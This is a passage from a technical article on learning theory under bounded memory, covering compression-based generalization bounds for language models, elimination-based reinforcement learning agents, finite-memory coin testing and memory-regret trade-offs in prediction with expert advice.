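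A bound like this might reflect only simple facts, such as which words are common. To check, they calculated the same kind of bound for Markov chains, which predict the next token from a fixed number of preceding ones. On the same collection of text, the best chain had a bound of 10.5 bits and a compressed GPT-2 model had one of 7.6 bits.

The token-level guarantee is narrower than the document-level one. It covers new draws of the next token in the contexts already in the data, but not new contexts. The researchers argue that the next token is often uncertain enough for good performance to require real generalization. They also found that an estimate of the quantity they bound correlated closely with GPT-2 models' accuracy on other tasks.

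The 70-billion-parameter model had the worst of the three LLaMA2 bounds because its name is about ten times as long as the smallest model's, while the amount of data is the same. But developers usually train larger models on more data. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models with about one parameter for every 20 training tokens, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a given computing budget. At three bits per parameter, the name then has 0.15 bits per training token whatever the model's size, so a larger memory does not weaken the guarantee if the data grow in proportion.

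They also derived an inequality that uses the fact that the loss varies little from token to token. In a typical example with three-bit parameters, the gap between the training loss and the expected loss on redrawn tokens is at most about 1.8 nats per token. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) The training loss is about 2 nats per token, and random guessing would give a loss of about 11. In tests on the Pythia family of models, with four bits per parameter, the bound improved as the models grew.

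### Descriptions shorter than the parameter list

Counting parameters can overstate how much a model has learned. A network with a billion parameters that has trained on only a few examples can be described briefly by giving its architecture, the random seed that set its initial weights, the training procedure and the examples. Prequential coding applies this idea to a full training run. A sender and a receiver start with identical networks. The sender encodes each batch of data using the current network's forecasts, and both then train on that batch, so their networks stay identical. At the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network.

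The message contains the data as well as the model. To estimate the information in the model alone, Finzi and colleagues subtracted the cost of encoding the same data with the final network. Their estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. It exceeded four bits per parameter for the models they tested, but the trend suggests it would fall below that somewhere between 20 and 30 billion parameters.

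Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Requential Coding* that this subtraction does not produce an actual code for the model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives the subtraction a firmer basis by proving that, on average, the extra bits due to learning during transmission limit the description length of the trained parameters. It then uses that length to bound the test error.

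Qiu and colleagues instead construct a code that leaves out the original data. A student network generates candidate batches of training data, and a separate teacher network determines which one the student trains on. The selection rule makes the chosen batches follow the teacher's probabilities. The code records only the chosen candidate's number, because the receiver can regenerate the candidate from a shared random seed. If the student and teacher make nearly the same forecasts, an early candidate is usually chosen, so its number is short.

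Suppose the data are coin flips, and the student gives heads a probability of 1/2 while the teacher gives it 3/4. Prequential coding of 1,000 real flips with the student's forecasts takes 1,000 bits. The new code, which selects a batch of 1,000 flips that follows the teacher's probabilities, takes at most about 210 bits on average. Once the student also gives heads a probability of 3/4, prequential coding still takes about 811 bits per batch because the flips remain unpredictable, while the new code takes only a few bits.

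For language models with the compute-optimal ratio of data to parameters, the code takes about one bit per parameter. For models with billions of parameters, this gives better guarantees than four-bit rounding, even if we assume that rounding does no harm. The guarantees also improve with scale, because the length of the code grows more slowly than the amount of training data.

A code this short does not reduce the memory needed to run the model. The name of a billion-parameter network takes 125 megabytes at one bit per parameter, but the network itself takes two gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The receiver can recover the network from its name only by repeating the student's entire training run.

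## An agent that eliminates environments from a fixed list

Learning to act is harder than learning to classify because an agent sees only the results of the actions it chooses and can miss evidence it needs, whereas a classifier receives the same examples whatever it predicts. Sunehag and Hutter designed their 2012 agent for the harder problem. It starts with a finite list of environments that includes the true one, and discards those that its observations contradict. In their longer 2015 treatment, they connect this approach to limited resources because they want a theory for agents that can maintain only a limited number of hypotheses.

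### How the agent chooses its actions

At each step the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A reward k steps away is worth γ^k times its size, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A policy is a rule that picks an action after every possible history.

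In the simplest version, every environment on the list is deterministic, so it predicts one observation and reward after each action. The agent repeats three steps.

1. It works out the most reward that any policy could earn in each remaining environment, and chooses the environment with the highest total.
2. It follows the best policy for the chosen environment.
3. It deletes every environment that made a wrong prediction. If the chosen one is among them, it goes back to step 1.

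Suppose a machine has three buttons, and the agent's list contains four environments that differ in how much each button pays.

| Environment | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| D | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The true environment is C. The agent begins with A, which predicts the highest reward, and presses red. It receives nothing and deletes A. The highest predicted reward is now 0.8 per press, in B and C, so the agent presses green, receives 0.8 and deletes D. It then presses green forever. It never learns whether B or C is true, because they differ only on the blue button, but it now earns as much per press as an agent that knew C was true.

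Optimism matters because an agent that weighs its hypotheses evenly can get stuck, even if its list is finite and contains the truth. Sunehag and Hutter give the example of a row of six positions. The agent starts at the first, where it can stay for a reward of 0. Each move to one of the middle four gives a reward of −1. The sixth gives a reward of 1 per step in the good environment and −1 per step in the bad one. With γ = 0.9, walking to the sixth position is worth about 3.1 in the good environment. In the bad one, the agent has to turn back, and the trip is worth about −6.1. An agent that gives each environment a weight of 1/2 values the trip at −1.5, so it stays at the first position and never learns which environment it is in. The optimistic agent goes because it values the trip at 3.1, the higher of the two values.

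### Why it ends up acting optimally

The true environment never makes a wrong prediction, so the agent never deletes it. The proof uses the finiteness of the list to show that the deletions eventually stop. With an infinite list, the agent could go on forever choosing an environment, finding it false and choosing another.

After the last deletion, all of the chosen environment's predictions about the agent's own path are correct, so the agent receives exactly the reward that environment predicts. That reward is at least as high as the best achievable in any remaining environment, including the true one. The agent therefore does as well as the best policy for the true environment.

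The proof also has to show that no other environment becomes more promising while the chosen one is still making correct predictions. Suppose that after 50 steps the agent could earn more in environment B than in the chosen one. B has not been eliminated, so it predicted the same rewards for those 50 steps. Then B already allowed a better plan at the start, which was to take the same actions for 50 steps and then follow the best plan for B, so the agent would have chosen B. This argument relies on discounting that reduces a reward by the same factor for each step of delay, so the ranking of two plans never reverses as time passes.

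The theorem sets no deadline. Two environments can agree for a million steps before they differ, so the last deletion can come arbitrarily late.

### Counting the bad steps

Sunehag and Hutter also limit how often the agent does badly. Call a step bad if the agent's future reward from that point is more than ε below the best possible from that point. With γ = 0.9, all rewards more than 44 steps away are worth less than 0.1 in total. If the chosen environment predicts the next 44 steps correctly, the agent receives everything it was counting on except an amount below 0.1, so for ε = 0.1 the present step is not bad. Bad steps can therefore occur only in the 44 steps before a contradiction. The truth survives, so a list M with |M| environments allows at most |M| − 1 contradictions. After replacing the 44 with a slightly larger but simpler expression, the limit on the number of bad steps is

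(|M| − 1) × (−ln(ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ).

For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the second factor is about 46. The upper bound is then 322 bad steps for eight environments and about 48 million for 2^20.

Each extra bit in the description of an environment doubles the length of the list and so roughly doubles the bound on bad steps. The finite-class formula required about 2,400 examples for the classifiers with a single 64-bit parameter, but for a list of 2^64 environments the bound here is about 8.5 × 10^20 bad steps, which would take 27 trillion years at one step per second. Bounded memory therefore makes the class finite, but usually far too large for this theorem to be useful.

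### Building environments from laws

The bound is much better if the environments share parts. Sunehag and Hutter treat an observation as a list of features, one of which is the reward. A law is a rule that predicts some of the features after a given history and action, and need not predict the others. A set of laws defines an environment if together they always predict every feature and never contradict each other.

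Suppose the observation consists of 20 features, each permanently 0 or permanently 1. There are 2^20 such environments, but they can all be built from 40 laws, each stating that one feature is always 0 or always 1. Each wrong prediction by the agent's chosen environment contradicts at least one of its laws. The 20 laws of the true environment are never contradicted, so there can be at most 40 − 20 = 20 contradictions. The limit on bad steps falls from 48 million to about 921.

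This example is easier than the bound suggests, because the first observation reveals all 20 features. But the same count applies if the agent must observe the features one at a time. Suppose there are 20 rooms, each with a lamp that is always on or always off, and an agent that enters one room per step and earns a reward if the lamp is on. A law such as "the lamp in room 7 is on" makes a prediction only when the agent enters room 7. There are again 40 laws and at most 20 contradictions.

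Deleting false laws leaves the agent with the same environments as deleting false environments, so laws don't make this agent faster. They give a better estimate of its existing speed, but they can't help where the agent really is slow, as with the combination lock.

### Environments that involve chance

Observations may never conclusively rule out an environment that involves chance. For example, a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time can still land heads three times in a row. Sunehag and Hutter's second agent therefore compares how probable the observations so far are under each environment on the list. It deletes an environment when this probability is at most z times the highest one, where z is a threshold between 0 and 1.

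An agent with z = 0.025 has three hypotheses for a coin's probability of heads: 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. After three heads, the 1/4 hypothesis gives the flips 1/27 of the probability that the 3/4 hypothesis does. This ratio is above z, so the agent keeps the 1/4 hypothesis. A fourth head lowers the ratio to 1/81, and the agent deletes the hypothesis. The agent deletes the 1/2 hypothesis after ten heads in a row.

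This agent can delete the true environment by mistake. For any one false environment, the chance that it ever assigns the observations at least 1/z times the probability that the true environment assigns them is at most z. By the union bound, the probability of a mistake is at most z(|M| − 1), which is 5 percent for the three coins. This is a second place where the proof needs a finite list, but a long list is not a serious obstacle. For 2^20 environments, z has to be about one in 21 million to keep the bound at 5 percent, and a false environment whose probability relative to the true one halves at each step reaches that threshold in 25 steps.

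If the agent never eliminates the true environment, its future reward eventually comes within any chosen ε of the best possible. The agent either eliminates each false environment or finds that its predictions about what the agent will see come to match those of the true environment. This theorem does not limit the number of bad steps.

*The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) gives such a limit for a different agent, called MERL. At each step, MERL finds the policy whose predicted reward differs most between two remaining environments. If the difference is large, it follows that policy for a while (67 steps for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1) and compares the reward it receives with both predictions. It deletes an environment once that environment's errors add up to more than chance would explain. If no large difference remains, it follows the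 best policy for the first environment on its list. MERL judges environments by total reward because it can't estimate how often each observation follows a given history. A general environment can depend on the whole history, and no history occurs twice.

With N environments and a failure probability of δ, the number of bad steps is at most of the order of

N / (ε²(1 − γ)³),

multiplied by the square of a logarithm that depends on N, δ, ε and γ. The constants in the proof are enormous. For eight environments, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, they give more than 10^15 steps.

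Lattimore and colleagues prove that the dependence on N is unavoidable in general by constructing N environments that each amount to a choice between N slot machines. A different machine is slightly better than the rest in each environment. As with the combination lock, trying one reveals nothing about the others. No agent can guarantee fewer than on the order of N log(1/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)³) bad steps, which matches MERL's limit except for logarithmic factors.

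Sunehag and Hutter object that MERL may try an action whose reward is known to be between 0 and 0.3 even when another is certain to give 0.9, because it seeks disagreement among the environments rather than reward. They combine MERL's rule for eliminating environments with optimistic choices and prove a similar bound, but only for γ = 0, where the agent considers only the next reward.

Much better bounds are possible if each observation carries information about many environments at once. *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that control physical systems with continuous states and actions. In that setting, regret (the total shortfall against the best policy) depends on the logarithm of the number of clearly distinct models. Going from 8 such models to 2^20 multiplies N by 131,072 but the logarithm by only about seven. For systems described by p real-valued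 parameters, regret grows with the square root of p. Doubling the memory for parameters then raises the bound by about 40 percent, while it would square the number of environments on a list.

### Traps

A class of two environments can be impossible to learn. In an example that Sunehag and Hutter take from Hutter's earlier work, the agent's first action leads either to heaven, where every reward is 1, or to hell, where every reward is 0. In one environment action 1 leads to heaven and action 2 to hell, and in the other the reverse is true. The class contains the true environment, and one bit is enough to identify it. But the agent has to choose before it has any evidence, and it can't undo the choice. If it picks at random, it loses half the possible reward on average, and any other rule loses at least half in one of the two environments.

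The optimistic agent's guarantees still hold here. Heaven is reachable in both environments, so the agent picks one environment and follows the best plan for it. If it lands in hell, it eliminates the environment it picked, and from then on every action is equally good. It has taken one bad step, well within the limit of 46, but it will never receive any reward. The guarantees compare the agent with the best policy from its present situation, even if its own mistake put it there. Lattimore and colleagues observe that an agent designed only to minimize bad steps could do well by deliberately entering a trap, because it could then never make another mistake.

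Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that the problem gets worse for very large classes. An agent that learns to act optimally, in this forward-looking sense, in every computable environment has to keep trying everything, because any untested plan might be better. They prove that unless the true environment offers nearly perfect rewards forever, every possible event eventually either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can't destroy itself. Sunehag and Hutter's agent explores less widely. It never takes an action that is harmful in all its remaining environments, but it will take a terrible risk if the potential reward in one of them is high enough.

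Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) finds that with such an assumption an agent's average regret per step can shrink to zero, which is impossible for environments in general. Sunehag and Hutter suggest an agent that first rules out any action that would be disastrous in at least one environment on its list and then chooses optimistically among the rest, but this rules out both actions in the heaven-and-hell example.

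*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. Over time, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and its requests become rare, even if some mistakes are irreversible and there are infinitely many possible situations. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, but it does not require a finite list of environments. Plaut and colleagues note that Kosoy (2019) assumes finitely many hypotheses because that earlier method has to update their probabilities by Bayes' rule, which is intractable without strong assumptions.

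### Learning from an infinite list

An agent can learn some infinite classes of environments. Multiplying regret by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, puts it between 0 and 1 and makes it easier to compare across discount factors. A class is learnable if we can choose one policy for each γ so that this scaled regret goes to zero in every environment in the class as γ approaches 1. As γ rises, later rewards matter more, so the agent can explore more. The two environments with heaven and hell do not form a learnable class, because any policy has scaled regret of at least 1/2 in one of them, however close γ is to 1.

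If every finite part of a countable class is learnable, the whole class is learnable. The proof numbers the environments. For each n, some set of policies learns the first n environments. For a given γ, the agent uses the largest n for which its regret is below 1/n in all of the first n environments. As γ approaches 1, this n grows without limit, so every environment is eventually included.

The disadvantage is that the agent learns slowly. Suppose a lock can have any whole number as its combination, and the agent earns 1 whenever it enters the right one. Learning the first n environments takes at most n − 1 wrong tries. If γ is 0.999999, the agent's future is worth a million steps of full reward, and the rule allows n = 1,000. To include combination number 2^20, the agent's future has to be worth about a trillion steps. The theorem guarantees that regret goes to zero in each environment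 as γ approaches 1, but no single value of γ is high enough for all of them.

Limiting the list to the number of hypotheses that fit in memory would allow a common level of patience. But it would not improve the guarantee for combination number 1,000, and with 64 bits the common level would be useless in practice.

The list of all computable environments contains traps, so it isn't learnable in this sense. An agent can still aim to act optimally from wherever it finds itself. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) shows that, with the usual form of discounting, some agents achieve this on average over time in all deterministic computable environments, but no computable agent does. Sunehag and Hutter's agent settles into optimal behavior for good when the list is finite, but the 2011 paper shows that no agent can do this in all deterministic computable environments without randomizing. An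 agent that stops exploring may miss a better option that appears later. Cohen and colleagues describe a later agent, Inq, that explores at random, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Its future reward converges to the best possible in every computable environment, including those that involve chance.

MERL can be modified to handle an uncountable class of environments if the class is compact. Lattimore and colleagues measure the distance between two environments by the largest difference in reward that any policy could get from them after any history. If the class is compact, it can be covered by finitely many balls, each containing all the environments within ε of its center. The modified MERL tests whole balls instead of single environments. Its bound is the same as before, except that N is the number of balls and the agent comes within 2ε of the best possible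 instead of ε. For some classes that are not compact, including the class of all computable environments, no agent has a finite bound that holds for the whole class.

Rounding parameters to fit in memory is similar to choosing the centers of such balls, and it can leave just as many hypotheses. Suppose a slot machine has an unknown chance of paying 1, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. A cover needs at least 50 balls, because an error of one percentage point in the chance changes the total reward by 0.1. Ten machines need at least 50^10 balls, or about 10^17, yet an agent can learn about all ten by trying each one many times. A cover therefore shows that a compact class is learnable, but its size can greatly overestimate how long learning takes.

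### The memory the agent needs

At one bit per environment, this agent's record of deletions takes 131 kilobytes for 2^20 environments and more than two million terabytes for 2^64. Recording laws instead takes less memory. In the example with 20 features, the agent can use 40 bits to record which of the 40 laws it has ruled out.

A more basic difficulty is that Sunehag and Hutter define an environment as a function of the entire history. The next reward may depend on what the agent did in its first step, or on whether it has pressed red more often than green. To check an environment's predictions in general, the agent has to store its whole history, as Hibbard's agent does, and that history eventually exceeds any fixed memory.

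Planning is also a problem, because the agent looks for the best of all policies, including those that depend on the whole history. Looking only 44 steps ahead loses less than 0.1 in reward for γ = 0.9, but with two actions the agent still has 2^44, or about 18 trillion, action sequences to compare in each deterministic environment. If the environment involves chance and has two possible observations at each step, the agent has to consider about 3 × 10^26 histories. It can go through them one at a time without storing them all, so time is more of an obstacle than memory. Lattimore and colleagues note that the time needed to calculate the best policy grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead, even if each forecast is instantaneous.

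Both problems become manageable if every environment on the list is a machine with a small number of states, say 1,024. The agent can then discard the history and store only the current state of each machine, which takes 10 bits per environment, or about 1.3 megabytes for 2^20 environments. To plan, it can work backward from the last of the 44 steps, calculating the best achievable reward from each state at each step. With two actions, this takes about 90,000 small calculations per environment, and the agent can reuse the same working memory for each one.

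An agent like this fits in a fixed memory, and the theorem applies to it as long as the true environment is on its list. Limiting memory justifies the finite list here only because it also limits the working memory of each hypothesis. If the world has more than 1,024 relevant states, the agent may eventually delete every environment on its list. Even if the true environment is on the list, the general bound allows 48 million bad steps.

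## A coin tester with a few memory states

One wrong prediction is enough to rule out a deterministic environment. If the environment involves chance, the learner has to accumulate evidence, and that takes memory. In *Learning with Finite Memory* (1970), Hellman and Cover calculated how well a learner can do with a fixed number of memory states. Such a learner keeps making mistakes forever, even if it has only two hypotheses and one of them is true.

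Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.6 or 0.4, with each equally likely at the start. A machine with m states receives an endless series of flips. Its next state depends on its current state, the latest flip and sometimes random numbers. Each state has a fixed answer, "0.6" or "0.4". The machine's error is the long-run probability that its answer is wrong.

The lowest achievable error depends on m and on how informative a single flip can be. The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. For heads this is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and for tails it is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Let g be the largest ratio divided by the smallest, which is 2.25 here. With equal priors, the lowest error is

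1 / (1 + g^((m−1)/2)).

For this coin, that is 40 percent with two states, about 31 percent with three and about 1.7 percent with eleven. Watching more flips doesn't reduce these percentages.

Hellman and Cover also give a formula for unequal priors, which applies as long as the prior odds are no more lopsided than g^(m−1). Beyond that point, the flips don't help the machine. With two states and prior odds of 3 to 1 in favor of 0.6, it can do no better than always answering "0.6".

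### Why the error can't reach zero

Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023) outline the proof in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*. For each state, they divide the share of time the machine spends there with the 0.6 coin by the share with the 0.4 coin. A machine that never erred would need states where this ratio was infinite or zero. But when the states are ordered by this ratio, neighbors differ by at most a factor of g, because the machine moves between states on the evidence of single flips. The largest ratio is therefore at most g^(m−1) times the smallest, or about 5.06 times for three states.

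Suppose the machine has the same error e with either coin. The ratio for all its "0.6" states together is (1 − e)/e, and for its "0.4" states it is e/(1 − e). These differ by a factor of ((1 − e)/e)², which is at most 5.06. So (1 − e)/e is at most 2.25, and e is at least 1/3.25, or about 31 percent.

### The near-optimal machine

A simple design is a counter that moves up one state after heads and down one after tails, and stays where it is if it can't go any further. It answers "0.6" in the upper half of its states and "0.4" in the lower half. Hellman (1972) derives the error of such counters in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*. The error is well above the minimum for all but the smallest counters.

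| States | Error of the plain counter | Lowest achievable error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 31% | 23% |
| 10 | 12% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 1.7% | 0.05% |

The plain counter spends too much time in the middle, where its state provides little evidence about the coin. With three states and the 0.6 coin, it spends 47 percent of its time at the top, 32 percent in the middle and 21 percent at the bottom. Hellman and Cover solve this by making the machine less likely to leave the end states. Suppose that when a flip would move it out of an end state, it moves with a probability of only 1 in 100. It then spends 69 percent of its time at the top, 0.5 percent in the middle and 31 percent at the bottom. The top state is still 2.25 times as common as the bottom one.

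Rarer exits from the end states bring the error closer to the minimum, but no three-state machine reaches it. A machine that never left an end state would keep the first answer it reached. If it started in the middle, a single flip would decide that answer, and it would be wrong 40 percent of the time. For this reason there is generally no best machine, only machines as close to the minimum error as we like. Permanent decisions also increase the error when there are more states. An 11-state machine that starts in the middle and stays at the first end it reaches is wrong 12 percent of the time instead of 1.7 percent. Deleting hypotheses for good, as Sunehag and Hutter's agent does, is therefore a poor use of a small memory.

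Random numbers can also replace counting. Suppose the coin is either fair or lands heads 99.99 percent of the time. Here g is 9,999, so two states are enough for an error of about 1 percent. The machine switches to "fair" whenever it sees tails, and each time it sees heads, it switches back to "biased" with probability 1/100. With the biased coin, tails come up about once in 10,000 flips, and the machine then gives the wrong answer for about 100 flips. With the fair coin, it alternates between giving the right answer for about 200 flips and the wrong one for about two. Without random numbers, the machine would have to wait for a run of perhaps seven heads, and it would need extra states to count them.

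Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, prove that randomization can save an unlimited number of states. For any m, there are problems in which every deterministic m-state machine does little better than guessing, while a randomizing machine with two states is almost always right. The saving looks smaller in bits, because Hellman shows that for any given problem, a deterministic machine needs only a fixed number of extra bits, whatever the memory size, to have a lower error than the best randomizing machine. For biases of 0.6 and 0.4, one extra bit is enough, because it doubles the number of states, and a plain counter with 2m states has a lower error than any machine with m states.

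### The missing premise

The error of a Bayesian learner with unlimited precision approaches zero as the flips accumulate. The learner starts with even odds that the coin's chance of heads is 0.6, multiplies those odds by 1.5 after each head, and divides them by 1.5 after each tail. If it answers with the likelier hypothesis, it is wrong about 2 percent of the time after 101 flips and less than one time in a billion after 1,001.

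To do this, the learner has to store the number of heads minus the number of tails, which eventually outgrows any fixed memory. The plain counter follows the same rule until it runs out of states.

This is a serious problem for the argument from bounded memory. By the standard convergence theorem for a finite class, a Bayesian learner's weight on the truth approaches 1 if the class contains the truth and the data distinguish its members. The theorem assumes that the learner can either store its weights ever more precisely or keep the whole history and recalculate them. A memory limit makes the class finite, as the theorem requires, but it also prevents the learner from doing either of these.

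The loss can be negligible in practice. Ten bits give 1,024 states, and with that many the lowest error for biases of 0.6 and 0.4 is about 10^(−180). But for biases of 0.501 and 0.499, the lowest error is 1.6 percent with 1,024 states and 40 percent with 100 states. A theorist can often replace convergence with a small permanent error, but the result is a different theorem that needs its own proof.

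This error depends on the number of states and the distance between the two hypotheses' closest biases, and has little to do with the number of hypotheses. Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, let an adversary choose a new bias before every flip, after seeing all earlier flips and all the machine's earlier states. Suppose the adversary must keep the bias between 0.6 and 0.7 under one hypothesis and between 0.3 and 0.4 under the other. Their theorem gives the same minimum error as for distinguishing a fixed bias of 0.6 from a fixed bias of 0.4, even though each range contains infinitely many biases.

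### A clock outside the machine

A machine can avoid the minimum error if something else keeps track of time. Berg and colleagues describe a four-state design by Cover whose error goes to zero, and a later design by Koplowitz that needs only three states.

For our two biases, a machine like Cover's could check for a run of heads, then a run of tails, then a longer run of each, and so on, changing its output only after a complete run. Suppose the runs in round i have length about log₂ i. With the 0.6 coin, the chance of a complete run in round i is then about 1/i^0.74 for heads and 1/i^1.32 for tails. Over all rounds, the chances for heads add up to infinity, while those for tails have a finite sum. The machine therefore finds infinitely many complete runs of heads but only finitely many of tails. From the first complete run of heads after the last complete run of tails, its output is always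 "0.6".

The four states record the machine's current answer and whether the present run is still unbroken. They don't record how long the run should be or when it started, so the machine has to read this from a clock whose count grows without limit. Berg and colleagues exclude clocks that aren't counted as part of a machine's memory, partly because they lead to such absurd results. For the argument from bounded memory, the clock's storage has to count toward M, just as a file of unlimited length would.

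### Biases from bounded memory

Once the near-optimal machine reaches an end state, it ignores most contrary evidence, much as a stubborn person does. *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (Wilson, 2014) develops this idea in economics, using a decision-maker who has finitely many memory states and receives a series of signals about the state of the world. The series has a fixed chance of ending after each signal, and when it ends, the decision-maker chooses between two actions. Wilson shows that the best use of the memory can produce confirmation bias, in which people give too little weight to evidence against what they already believe. It can also produce polarization. For example, two copies of the coin tester at opposite ends of their range can see the same ten flips and both keep their answers.

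Such stubbornness is useful only if the truth stays the same. *Learning in Hidden Markov Models with Bounded Memory* (Monte and Said, 2010) studies a world that can change between signals. Suppose that before each flip there is a 24 percent chance that someone swaps the current coin for the other one, where one coin has a 0.6 chance of heads and the other 0.4. A two-state machine that answers according to the last flip is then right about 55 percent of the time. A Bayesian with unlimited memory does no better, because the last flip always outweighs everything before it. Even if swaps are rare and a longer memory would help, the best symmetric two-state machine uses no random numbers.

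In *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2026) limit what agents can recall instead of what they can store. The agents consider the truth possible from the start, but at any time they remember only a random sample of their experiences and treat it as complete. If the average sample size stays fixed, their beliefs keep fluctuating however much experience they have. As the average sample size grows, their long-run behavior approaches that of agents with perfect memory.

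### Describing hypotheses and holding them

The coin tester compares only two hypotheses. When there are more, it matters that an agent can describe far more hypotheses than it can hold in memory at once. A thousand bits are enough to specify any one of about 2^1,000 hypotheses, or 10^301. If the agent stores a 10-bit weight for each hypothesis, the same memory can hold weights for only 100, with no room left for the hypotheses themselves.

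An agent can sometimes compare hypotheses without storing a separate weight for each. For the 99 coin biases from 1 to 99 percent, it only needs to count heads and tails, because it can calculate every weight from these two counts. It can also consider hypotheses one at a time. Hellman describes a deterministic machine shaped like a star, with an arm for each hypothesis. The machine moves outward along an arm when the data fit that hypothesis and inward when they don't, switching to the next arm when it can't move further inward. In Hellman's example, the biases are 0.75, 0.4 and 0.2, and the machine judges flips in blocks of 100. A block with 60 or more heads supports 0.75, one with 30 or fewer supports 0.2, and anything in between supports 0.4. A star with 100 arms of 100 positions each has 10,000 positions, which takes only 14 bits to record, plus the memory needed to judge a block.

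Such methods are slow. Berg and colleagues note that a learner can find Raz's hidden string of 1,000 bits with little more than 1,000 bits of memory if it waits for samples that contain a single 1, each of which reveals one bit of the string. But only 1,000 of the 2^1,000 possible samples contain a single 1.

### Prediction with expert advice

Computer scientists have measured how much worse a learner does when it holds too few hypotheses, in a problem called prediction with expert advice. On each of T days, the learner follows one of n experts and then sees every expert's loss, a number between 0 and 1. Its regret is its total loss minus the smallest total loss of any expert. The experts correspond to hypotheses, but none of them has to be right.

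The standard method, multiplicative weights, gives every expert a weight and follows each with a probability proportional to its weight. Every day it reduces each weight in proportion to that expert's loss, for example by 10 percent for a loss of 1 and 5 percent for a loss of 0.5. Its regret is on the order of √(T log n), but it must store n weights. *Memory Bounds for the Experts Problem* (Srinivas, Woodruff and colleagues, 2022) proves that a learner with an average regret of δ per day needs at least on the order of n/(δ²T) bits of memory. The bound holds even if the days are independent and each expert has a fixed chance of being right.

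*Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space* (Peng and Zhang, 2022) gave the first method that works with much less than n memory for any sequence of losses fixed in advance. The learner keeps a small pool of experts, regularly adds a few at random and uses multiplicative weights within the pool. It drops an expert if one that joined earlier has done about as well or better since the later one arrived. If it dropped the experts with the worst averages instead, one that joined during a lucky stretch could displace the best expert. The learner can do nearly as well as the best expert without identifying it, even though identifying even an approximately best expert takes memory proportional to n.

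Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning*, improved the method to match the limit of Srinivas and colleagues, apart from logarithmic factors. With n experts, T days and memory S, the regret is about √(nT/S). Suppose there are 2^20 experts and the learner wants an average regret of 0.01 per day. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the low-memory bound, multiplicative weights needs about 140,000 days, while a learner with very little memory needs about 10 billion. With enough memory, the time needed grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, but with a small fixed S it grows in proportion to the number. The method's minimum memory also increases slowly with T, so no fixed M is enough for every T.

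The lower bound implies that an agent with 1,000 bits of memory that treats all 2^1,000 hypotheses it can describe as experts would need on the order of 10^302 days to reach the same target of 0.01. The bound applies to experts with nothing in common. Peng and Rubinstein suggest that better trade-offs may be possible when the experts are related, as coin biases are.

Similarly, *Lookahead identification in adversarial bandits* (2026) finds that when the learner sees only the loss of the option it chose, low regret takes very little memory, but identifying the best option takes memory proportional to the number of options.

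The learner needs more memory if an adversary sees its past choices before setting each day's losses. Peng and Rubinstein prove that, with n experts, the learner then needs memory of about √n to bring its average regret to zero, and that this is enough. For 2^1,000 experts, that is 2^500. If the adversary also knows the probabilities with which the learner is about to choose, the requirement rises to about n, which is about as much as storing a weight for every expert.

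## A predictor facing a world that runs a copy of it

The hardest adversary for a learner that follows experts knows the probabilities of the learner's next choice. An adversary can compute these by running a copy of the learner, which takes no more memory than the learner has. So for any deterministic predictor with K states, there is a world with at most K states in which the predictor is wrong at every step.

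### A world that contradicts every prediction

Suppose a predictor receives one bit at a time and guesses the next. Its four states record the last two bits, and it always predicts that the next bit will equal the earlier of the two. If the bits alternate or never change, it soon predicts every bit correctly.

Now let the world run a copy of this predictor, starting in the same state, and emit the opposite of each prediction.

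| Step | Last two bits | Prediction | World's bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 01 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

After four steps the predictor is back in its starting state. The world repeats 1, 1, 0, 0 forever, and every prediction is wrong.

The same construction defeats any deterministic K-state predictor. The world only stores the copy's state, so it needs at most K states. The world takes no input, so its current state determines all later bits. Some state must recur within K steps, and from then on the bits repeat with a period of at most K.

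A different K-state machine could predict this world. *Unreasonable Effectivness of Deep Learning* (2018) points out that n states are enough to predict a sequence of period n without error, if the predictor is built for that sequence. A four-state machine that steps through 1, 1, 0, 0 would get every bit right. Although each K-state world has a perfect K-state predictor, no deterministic K-state predictor can learn all of them.

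*Finite-Memory Prediction as Well as the Empirical Mean* (2011) studies a related problem, comparing finite-state predictors with the best constant prediction chosen in hindsight. It proves that here, too, the sequence with the highest regret keeps the predictor in a loop of states forever.

A copy of the predictor is harmless if the world doesn't invert the copy's output. If the world emitted each prediction unchanged, the predictor would always be right.

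### What it takes to learn the class

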